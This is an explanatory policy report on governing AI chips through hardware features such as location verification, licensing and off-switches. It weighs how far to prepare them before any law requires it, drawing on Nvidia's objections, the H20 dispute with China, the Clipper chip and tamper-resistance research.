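# How far to prepare AI chip governance before any law requires it

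## AI chip governance features and the five stages of preparation

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Leading examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. AI chip governance means using this hardware to check or enforce rules about AI, such as which countries may buy advanced chips or how much computing a company may put into one model. Existing rules rely mostly on companies' own reports. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary scheme, and found that none had an independent technical way to verify the computing figures that developers report.

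A government could one day require chips that supply such evidence. Designing, building and distributing them takes years, and specialists disagree about how much of that work to do before a law requires it.

### Why chips are a point of control

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hardware as a promising place to apply rules because a chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time, while data and algorithms copy easily and cross borders unnoticed. Large training runs also use a great deal of power in buildings that outsiders can find, and the number of arithmetic operations in a run is a rough measure of what the resulting model can do. High-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect little else.

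Few firms make AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research institute that tracks AI trends, the top five designers had shipped about 20 million in total by the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia designed roughly half of those chips, which had about two thirds of the computing capacity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips were about 6 percent of the 2025 total and come through a separate manufacturing chain, so a feature that Nvidia and TSMC adopted would not cover them.

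Ownership is also fairly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show that public information links 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners holds the rest. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's separate catalog of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the chips.

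Neither exporters nor US officials have a reliable way to learn who holds an AI chip after it leaves the country, and export rules have made this a practical problem. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, tightening the rules in 2023 and partly loosening them in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers nonetheless brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

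### What a governance feature would do

A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level code that runs on the device) or its enclosure that lets an outside party verify or enforce a rule about the chip. The literature usually says "hardware-enabled mechanism", or HEM. Ansari counts 20 proposed mechanisms, but most policy discussion concerns four kinds of function:

- Location verification bounds where a chip is, in the simplest version by timing its replies to servers at known positions.
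- Licensing makes a chip slow down or stop unless it holds a current authorization from its maker or a regulator.
- Bandwidth limits cap the high-speed traffic between chips, so that an owner cannot join enough of them to train a frontier model.
- Workload verification reports or checks what a chip has computed, for example the number of operations in a training run, ideally without exposing the model or the data.

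The stronger versions of all four features depend on a root of trust, the small protected part of a chip that holds its secret keys. The chip can use such a key to produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and the firmware it runs. An outside party typically sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed message containing that number and a fingerprint of its firmware. The outside party then checks the signature against a public key it already has. It does not need to trust the chip's owner, but it does need the chip's key to stay secret, because anyone who extracts that key can sign false statements.

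Much of this exists in commercial products. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early report on the idea, cites the iPhone, which blocks unauthorized applications, and Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Current AI chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia have many of the components a governance feature would need. But their makers did not design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and under an export rule the owner may be that attacker. Nvidia's H100 tracks operations, memory accesses and power draw, but Ansari regards its counters as weak evidence against an adversary because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

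### From architecture to installed base

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how engineers design a chip. They start with a list of requirements and choose an architecture, which is the structure of the circuit's logic. They then design or license each component and use software to turn the result into a physical layout for a specific manufacturing process, simulating and testing along the way. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer.

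Tape-out is when the designer sends the finished files to the factory. The factory turns them into photomasks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit, and changing the circuits after that is expensive. Fabrication takes hundreds of steps. Packaging plants then cut the silicon wafers into chips, discard the bad ones, join the good ones to their memory and test the package at extreme temperatures and voltages. Manufacturers mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers.

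Nvidia's Rubin chips illustrate how long the last stages can take. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia Rubin architecture taped out with six chips at TSMC* reported that the chips were in testing, with trial production still ahead. In January 2026, all six were back from manufacturing and Nvidia expected customers to deploy them in the second half of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026). Nvidia later set production shipments for the fall, and Epoch AI found no Rubin revenue in the company's accounts for the quarter ending in July. A design started from scratch takes much longer. In Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026), an analyst said "you won't see silicon for three years".

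Engineers have fewer places to add a governance feature at each stage. Before tape-out, they can put one anywhere, including the core of the main chip. After tape-out, the main chip's design is fixed, but a board designer can still add a companion chip. Once the server is in a data center, a feature can only be added through firmware, software, a replacement part or something fitted around the outside. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares these options for flexHEG, a proposal to seal AI chips in tamper-resistant enclosures with a processor that checks compliance with rules.

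| Where the feature goes | Can it reach existing chips? | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chip or its circuit board | No | The chip designer's, heavily | Long preparation for every chip type |
| Separate hardware, such as a replacement network card or an enclosure | Yes | Less from the chip designer | An attacker may find it easier to detach |
| Firmware | Yes | Whoever holds the signing key for that component | Relies on security already in the device |
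| Software on the server's ordinary processors | Yes | Possibly nobody's | Easiest to alter or replace |

Separate hardware, firmware and software are all ways to retrofit a feature, meaning to add it to chips that already exist. Changing the main chip requires new silicon and therefore a new tape-out. Changing the circuit board is an intermediate case because it requires new hardware but can leave the main chip's circuits unchanged.

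The same policy goal can often be pursued through firmware on existing chips or new hardware in future ones. An earlier proposal for an off-switch, for example, would use firmware and the security hardware in existing chips. That is the fastest version to deploy, but a sophisticated physical attack on one point could defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a follow-up, therefore proposes thousands of separate security blocks in future chips, each checking for authorization on its own. According to Ansari, 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area, but they could not be added to H100s already in use.

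The installed base is all the AI chips in use at a given time, and a feature's coverage is the share of the installed base's computing power that has the feature. Retrofits can raise coverage among chips that customers already own. Building a feature into new chips raises coverage only as those chips come into use and make up more of the installed base's computing power. Growing sales speed this up, and the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that older Nvidia generations have tended to fall below half of cumulative computing power only about four years after their introduction. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects a transition of several years in which older chips keep running with limited guarantees or none.

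### The five stages

Preparation can stop at five points between an idea and a working fleet. What exists when the work stops defines each of them.

The **research** stage ends with a paper that sets out what the feature should do, which attackers it must withstand and how it might work. Ansari judges that on-chip metering, a count of operations that the owner cannot falsify, is still at this stage. If a mandate (a law or binding rule that requires a governance feature) arrived now, all the physical work would remain to be done and some basic questions would be unanswered. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers, list questions about resisting tampering by states, protecting trade secrets and working with many different chips and network layouts.

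**A prototype** is a working demonstration on real hardware that nobody has yet hardened or sold. It shows that the function is possible and gives other people something to attack. Petrie and Aarne's requirements for flexHEG show how much work remains to turn a prototype into a product. The feature must fit standard racks and cooling, keep the connections between chips about as fast as before, rarely raise false alarms and not make the hardware less reliable. They guess that added cost becomes a significant burden at 1 to 2 percent in ordinary conditions, or 5 percent where a regulation requires the feature.

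**A standard** is a specification that others can implement, covering things like message formats, key handling and the attacks a compliant device must survive. It may come with a reference design, a published implementation that any maker can inspect and build from. Some parts already exist. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest extending OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for roots of trust. They also note that no existing standard applies to tamper protection suitable for AI chips. Even with a finished standard, each company would have to build the feature into its own chips and check that the combination is sound.

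**A tape-out-ready design** is a complete, tested layout that a factory could make. The engineering is done, and the remaining steps are to make the masks, fabricate and package the chips, assemble the servers, and replace the chips already in use, which is slow. The design is specific to one manufacturing process and usually to one chip, so part of the work would be out of date if a mandate came a generation later.

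**A fielded feature** is present in chips that customers already own, even if nobody has switched it on. CNAS notes that governments need not use the functions as soon as the chips have them. The remaining work is largely institutional. Someone has to hold the keys, run the servers, patch flaws, track who owns which chip and inspect for tampering, and the law has to settle who may use the function and for what. Chips made before the feature was introduced lack it unless they are retrofitted.

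The stages need not come in this order. A firmware feature has no tape-out, so its nearest equivalent to a manufacturable design is a tested, signed release that the maker holds back until a law requires it. One feature can be at several stages at once. CNAS proposed starting with simple licenses in the firmware of exported chips, then moving on to tamper-evident devices and to hardening the silicon of later generations. Readiness ratings can blur these differences. Ansari's scale runs from "speculative" to "currently deployable", and its top tier includes both functional prototypes and production systems. These may be years apart, which matters to a government with a deadline.

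### How far to go

Each further stage should shorten the wait between a mandate and chips that comply with it. Each also costs more and commits its sponsors more firmly to one design, which may prove insecure, poorly matched to the chips of the day or unwanted. O'Gara and colleagues argue for keeping options open. Researchers cannot foresee which policies will need these tools or whether those policies will be desirable, but lead times are too long to wait until the need is clear, so they should build tools that governments and developers can later use or ignore. This is a good reason to prepare something, but it gives much less guidance on how far to go, because a paper and a running fleet both provide options, and the fleet is far harder to ignore.

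Some critics would build nothing because they think any function that lets an outsider control a chip is dangerous. Others, also cautious, would fund only research until questions about tampering and privacy are answered. Advocates of prototypes reply that only real hardware can answer those questions. Others would start with shared standards and open reference designs, so that competing chipmakers and wary governments can inspect and adopt the same ones. Another option is to finish the designs but not manufacture them, which gets the slow engineering done without putting anything in customers' machines. The most ambitious option is to ship the features now, in chips already on sale, so that a future law would only have to require turning them on.

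## The case against building any governance feature into chips

Nvidia has made the best-known case against building governance features into chips. In August 2025 it published a statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in reply to proposals for GPUs that someone could shut down remotely. Nvidia wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have" kill switches, which let a remote party disable a chip, or backdoors, which give hidden access to a chip or its data.

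### Why Nvidia calls built-in controls dangerous

Security engineers usually protect a system with several layers of safeguards, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Nvidia argues that a kill switch undermines this approach because it is a single point of failure. An attacker who learned to operate it could disable every chip that had it, and hospitals, airports and carmakers, as well as AI companies, use Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia also cites Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that let programs read data they should not see. Governments and manufacturers cooperated to remove those flaws, and Nvidia thinks it would be perverse for a law to require new ones.

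Nvidia objects most to controls in hardware. Engineers can patch faulty software, but they cannot cheaply change a circuit after tape-out. Nvidia called a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It does support remote monitoring and diagnostic software that customers choose to run, and it puts phone features such as "find my phone" in the same class because the phone's owner controls them.

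Nvidia's examples of CT scanners and air-traffic radar suggest a wider danger than current proposals would create. Members of Congress introduced the main US bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025 to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft excludes consumer hardware and devices that run AI outside data centers, and it avoids mandatory kill switches. But a hospital that rents computing power from a cloud company may still depend on chips the bill covers.

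### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip. The US National Security Agency developed it to encrypt phone calls and data, and the government introduced it in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy, which investigators with legal authority could combine. With every call the chip also sent a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, containing that call's encryption key in a form that only the government could unlock. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless this field passed a check.

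In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to get around the Clipper chip's system for giving investigators access to encrypted calls. The chip sent a field that investigators could unlock to get the call's key, but the check on that field was only 16 bits long. A random field would pass about once in 65,536 tries, so a computer could keep trying until one did. The caller would still have the chip's strong encryption, but investigators who unlocked the field would find a useless key. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that has long opposed encryption backdoors, and political support for it collapsed.

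Blaze's method for exploiting the flaw let users lock the government out, but it gave outsiders no way to listen to anyone's calls. Nvidia nevertheless describes the flaw as an opening for malicious parties, and the center describes it as unauthorized access through the backdoor.

A governance feature in an AI chip has to withstand both outsiders who want to seize the control and use it against the chip's owner, which is Nvidia's main fear, and owners, such as smugglers, who want to evade the control and keep using the chip. Blaze found a flaw of the second kind in Clipper, so Clipper is better evidence that owners may evade a control than that hackers will take it over. Clipper's commercial failure supports Nvidia more directly. Few customers wanted a phone that the government held a key to, and a foreign buyer might feel the same about a chip that the US government has some control over.

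### China's accusations against the H20

Nvidia published its statement days after China's internet regulator accused it of selling chips with such functions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. The accusation concerned the H20, which Nvidia designed as a less powerful relative of the H100 to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration blocked the H20's sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in July.

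By then, chip tracking was already a public issue. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors. Two days later, the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks".

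Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's announcement, which gave two grounds for summoning Nvidia. US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down its chips was mature. The regulator named no expert, described no test and identified no such function in the H20 itself. Nvidia immediately denied the accusation, and a spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) also based its argument on the US bill, which had not passed.

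A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The effect on buyers mattered more:

- On August 10 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV called the H20 neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe, and reminded consumers that they could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.
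- On August 12 Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that authorities had been sending companies notices against using the H20 for several weeks. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work.
- On August 18 Chinese media reported that the internet company Tencent had enough GPUs and no plans to buy H20s. ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, summarized the report.

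Shortly before the summons, Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion, according to Asia Times. But H20 sales never recovered. They were $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April and about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

### How much the accusation mattered

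Beijing had other reasons to turn down the H20. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American AI technology clashed with China's drive for self-reliance, which the export controls of October 2022 had greatly accelerated. The move to domestic chips was well under way before the summons. In August the Chinese chip designer Cambricon reported that its revenue had risen more than 4,000 percent in the first half of the year. ETO's summary of Tencent's reported reasons lists more efficient software and domestic chips but does not mention backdoors.

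American officials also gave Chinese buyers reasons to be wary. The treasury and commerce secretaries publicly called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth. Geopolitechs thinks these remarks sharply increased Chinese skepticism. Tech Edition reported in *Nvidia's H20 chip faces growing distrust in China* (2025) that Nvidia had also agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue.

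The stricter guidance for government work is consistent with real concern about security. But the Ministry of State Security had advised people in sensitive positions to use Chinese chips, so the security and industrial motives led to the same purchases, and sales figures can't cleanly separate the two. The accusation probably made it easier for Beijing to discourage purchases it already disliked.

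An earlier case also suggests that such accusations do not depend on governance features. In March 2023 the same regulator opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, a US maker of memory chips. In May, two years before the Chip Security Act was introduced, it announced that Micron had failed, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

Nvidia faced the accusation even though no law required tracking and the regulator had not shown that the chip had a tracking function. Customers could not easily check its denial. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, acknowledged that Congress had not passed the bill but wrote that Nvidia might have added tracking anyway, since its chips have private areas with encrypted data. Advocates of open designs see this as a reason to let outsiders inspect the hardware.

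The episode still does not show that shipping a feature would have been harmless. The regulator had to rely on what unnamed experts supposedly said. A documented tracking function would have given it proof that might have persuaded buyers who had no interest in Beijing's industrial policy. Qian (2025), in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*, also tied the regulator's concern to the American proposals. Public discussion of a feature can evidently reduce trust in a company somewhat before anyone builds the feature, and Nvidia cannot prevent that discussion by staying out of it.

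### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the group's president, John Neuffer, wrote that members could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He said that rushing complex and unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips, and offered to work with Congress on other ways to stop smuggling.

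Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, developed the point about trust in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He predicted that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free" and that American allies would have to choose between better chips and chips that seemed more private. Flynn accepted that companies have "valid commercial reasons" to verify location, but he objected to a government mandate because it would create the impression that Washington controls the chips. His evidence was indirect. He cited some countries that were looking to replace American software and others that had banned certain products from government use, but no customer who had rejected a chip because it could report its location.

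The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking function might learn where sensitive government and military systems are, because manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. If the function could also disable chips, the attacker might shut those systems down. Old chips could keep their flaws for years after the rules changed. The center also doubts that location checks would work well. Owners can fake some kinds of location reports, and methods that rely on timing are often imprecise. Even an accurate location may not reveal who controls a chip, because a server in Singapore could belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company.

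Trade associations add that many data centers have little or no internet connection, so their chips could not respond to a remote server. Asia Times reports another complaint, that a location check may find smuggled chips only after a Chinese company has already installed them. These are good reasons not to rely on location checks alone, but weaker reasons to build nothing. US officials currently learn very little about where exported chips go, so a check that catches some smugglers or shows investigators where to look would be an improvement.

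Nvidia has also disputed that there is much smuggling. In October 2026 it called the diversion of controlled products insignificant, "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already has. Epoch AI's median estimate, however, is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's total by the end of 2025. On December 1, 2026, Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the month before, gave an interview to two House committees. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had earlier denied, as Gioino reported in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026).

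### Whether tracking is feasible

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that the company could implement the bill's requirements. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

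The claim that Nvidia privately said it could implement chip tracking comes from one man, Rep. Foster, who wants the bill to pass. Foster said that Nvidia's people never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his story. He also did not ask Nvidia why it wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

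The account fits what Nvidia has said and done elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips, and confirmed that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in. Independent experts had told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was in Nvidia's products. By December 2026 Nvidia was planning to make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

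It is therefore hard to defend calling basic location checks infeasible, but easier to defend calling them untested. A tool that honest customers run on their own servers has not been tested against a smuggler who can physically tamper with the chip and has a strong motive to fake its location. Foster's account does not cover how well Nvidia's methods would work against such a smuggler.

### Where the kill switch argument stops

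Much of Nvidia's argument does not apply to location verification. The ping-based version times a chip's signed replies to a server at a known position. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 150 kilometers of distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of it, and so cannot be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometers away. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delay.

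This process disables nothing, and the server does not see what the chip is computing. *Transformer's Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also says that timing checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. An attacker who extracted one chip's key could answer for that chip from elsewhere, which would help a smuggler but give no power over anyone else's chips. A break would therefore do much less damage than a break in a kill switch, but someone who stole the central records could learn roughly where many chips were, and any new firmware code may contain bugs.

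Nvidia accepts monitoring that the customer controls, so its remaining objection would be about consent. A smuggler would never agree to a location check, so an export rule cannot make the check optional. The rule must also specify what happens if a chip does not respond. An inspector could visit, the exporter could stop supplying that customer, or a kill switch could disable the chip.

Critics have reason to worry that building one governance feature into chips could lead to more intrusive ones. Export Compliance Daily reported that some policy experts expected this to happen with a location requirement. The Senate version of the bill would order a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in 2027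 requiring a GPU's license to be verified before it can connect.

Nvidia's argument is strong against that kind of licensing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading the off-switch over thousands of blocks on a chip, which makes it harder for an owner to remove. But whoever issues the authorizations still holds signing keys that an attacker would badly want, and a mistake or outage at the issuer could stop many chips at once. The danger isn't entirely new, because Nvidia already signs the firmware for its chips and a thief with those keys could do serious harm. But customers can decide when to install a firmware update, while a chip that needs regular authorization would stop without it.

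### Whether the objections apply to research and prototypes

Nearly all the harms that Nvidia and the trade groups describe would occur after chips with the feature reached customers. A research paper or laboratory prototype cannot leak a hospital's location. Their complaints that the features are untested also imply that someone should test them. Transformer reported that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before it legislated. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to lead it. In effect, they were asking for the research, prototype and standard stages.

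The groups also objected that nobody had validated the technology at a global deployment scale, which preparation alone could not do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because companies would have to deploy the feature widely to show that it is ready for deployment. A trial on a small number of customers' machines, in a few willing data centers, would be a more reasonable test.

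Someone who opposes all mandates might also have a reason to oppose prototypes, because legislators find it easier to require something that already works. When Foster and his colleagues introduced the bill, they said that the technology existed, and each successful demonstration strengthens that claim and makes it harder to argue that a mandate is infeasible. The Chinese regulator likewise cited the supposed maturity of Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology. This is a serious argument against building a prototype of a kill switch, which critics consider dangerous even when it works as designed.

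This argument is less persuasive for location checks. Congress wrote its bill without waiting for a finished product, and the bill as introduced would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification. If it passed while manufacturers had nothing ready, they would likely produce the rushed, unproven security features that Neuffer warned about.

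## The case for stopping at research until the open questions are answered

Some people accept that governments may one day need governance features but would fund only research for now. Research costs little compared with chip development, and universities can do much of it on grants. The results are public, so rival governments and chipmakers can check them for mistakes. If a design fails, its sponsors can drop it without recalling any hardware.

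Each stage after research makes a mistake harder to undo. A standard encourages many companies to adopt the same approach, tape-out fixes that approach in circuits, and a feature in deployed chips may stay in use for years. If the design is insecure, a regulator could rely on signed reports that chip owners know how to fake. Ansari warns that this false sense of security could also delay work on something better.

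Ansari applies similar reasoning to legislation, arguing that governments should fund the research before they write the rule. A law that depends on an immature mechanism creates duties that nobody can enforce, which damages the regulator's credibility. But Ansari wants the work to go beyond papers and calls for functional prototypes of on-chip metering.

### How mature the proposals are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms on a scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a concept) to 9 (a proven system).

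| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud billing records, coarse monitoring of power use, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Location checks in software, a registry of chips, attestation with existing commercial security hardware |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | On-chip metering, proof of training, flexHEG, off-switches, licensing enforced by hardware |
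| Speculative | 1 | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties, bandwidth limits built into chips |

Some mechanisms get two ratings because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not. Attestation, for example, works commercially for cloud customers, but Ansari puts a version that could withstand a state with physical access in the "requires R&D" tier.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. The core of a treaty system would be on-chip metering, proof of training (a record inspectors can use to check how a developer produced a model), flexHEG, off-switches, physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain. The first four require R&D. Inspection, an important exception, is ready now, and some supply chain controls are already in force. Domestic regulation can rely much more on cloud records and customer identity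 checks, which are available or close to it.

These ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature. Ansari did not survey experts, took the more conservative view where sources disagreed, and notes that secret work may be further ahead. The ratings can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use, but by late November researchers had published several tests of the idea.

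### Three kinds of adversary

Whether a mechanism is secure enough depends on who is trying to defeat it. O'Gara and colleagues use a classification from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, which sorts adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they mind being caught.

- A minimal adversary spends little on attacks and very much wants to avoid discovery.
- A covert adversary will spend heavily but still wants to avoid discovery.
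- An overt adversary will spend very heavily and does not care who finds out.

Typical private companies are minimal adversaries. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has invited proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms, thinks regulators don't need special hardware to verify what such companies do. If a regulator wanted a governance feature anyway, the signed firmware and roots of trust in current chips might be enough.

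Petrie and Aarne treat AI developers under domestic regulation as covert adversaries. They compare them to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to cheat on emissions tests. A company that cheats has to keep the group small because any member might talk. A state that secretly breaks a treaty is also a covert adversary, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to the job, and it may have helped design the mechanism it wants to defeat.

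A state becomes an overt adversary when it openly abandons a treaty. Petrie and Aarne imagine such a state assigning thousands of experts to find a flaw that works on its whole fleet of chips. Longview thinks hardware probably cannot stop an overt adversary. Longview calls covert adversaries the "sweet spot" for technical work, because a good chance of detection may be enough to deter them.

A chip feature that is secure enough for a domestic reporting law could fail badly as an export control. Smugglers act covertly while moving chips through a country that cooperates with the United States, but once the chips reach a country that American inspectors cannot enter, the new owner can take them apart openly.

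### When evidence of tampering is enough

Hardware engineers distinguish several kinds of protection against tampering. In O'Gara and colleagues' definitions, tamper-proof hardware defeats every relevant attacker, while tamper-resistant hardware costs more to defeat than some attackers can afford. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't stop it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

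Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, and compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency keeps accounts of nuclear material, inspects sites and monitors them remotely, so a country that diverts material is likely to leave evidence, even though the agency can't physically prevent it. Ansari thinks a state's best laboratories could alter individual AI chips, but that altering thousands of them would be economically implausible.

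Evidence of tampering is a good safeguard when cheating requires altering many chips, as faking a whole site's reports might, but a poor one when a few are enough. If an operator has opened 1 percent of the chips at a site, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one opened chip. If the operator needed to open only 10 chips out of 100,000, that chance would fall to 3 percent. Petrie and Aarne note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a model.

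The calculation also depends on inspectors being able to get in and recognize an opened chip. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is suitable where inspection is possible and nobody has to stop the misuse immediately. They would also have each chip send a frequent signal that all is well, so that silence would prompt an investigation. But if an agreement forbids a state from using its chips in some way next year, proof that it broke the seals would come too late, so the enclosure would have to disable the chip before the owner got past it.

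### Tampering by a state that owns the chip

Engineers have for decades built sealed enclosures to protect small devices that hold cryptographic keys. The US government certifies such devices under the FIPS 140 standard. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold the only four devices with the highest rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device.

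It is uncertain how well this experience transfers to AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, and that nobody has extensively tested the existing protections on high-performance chips. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or liquid through while keeping out an attacker's tools.

Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per chip. That cost decides whether the mechanism is useful. A state that needs a month of laboratory work for each chip cannot convert a fleet, but if the job takes an hour on an assembly line, the enclosure gives little protection. The cost can't be worked out from a design on paper, partly because makers of secure enclosures keep their methods secret. A useful trial would have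 skilled attackers with a stated budget try to open enclosures around working AI chips, then report how long each took and whether inspectors could detect the tampering.

### Protecting and replacing secret keys

A stolen key can undo a mechanism even if the rest of the chip is intact. One proposed defense uses a physically unclonable function to derive the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the enclosure. Cutting the enclosure changes these differences, so the chip can no longer produce the key. But the chip still has to reconstruct the key for each use, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might capture it then.

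Small circuits are harder to protect. The embedded off-switch proposal would give each of its thousands of security blocks about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for defenses against leaks and deliberate faults, judging by how much space those defenses take up in smart cards and payment terminals.

Keys also need replacing. The same off-switch design would store the license issuer's public key in memory that the factory sets permanently, so an owner could not swap in a false key. But if someone stole the matching private key, the chips could not switch to a new key. Letting updates change the key would avoid this problem but make the update system a target. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip accept an update only when a set number of governments or other parties have signed it. But those parties might disagree and leave a known flaw unpatched.

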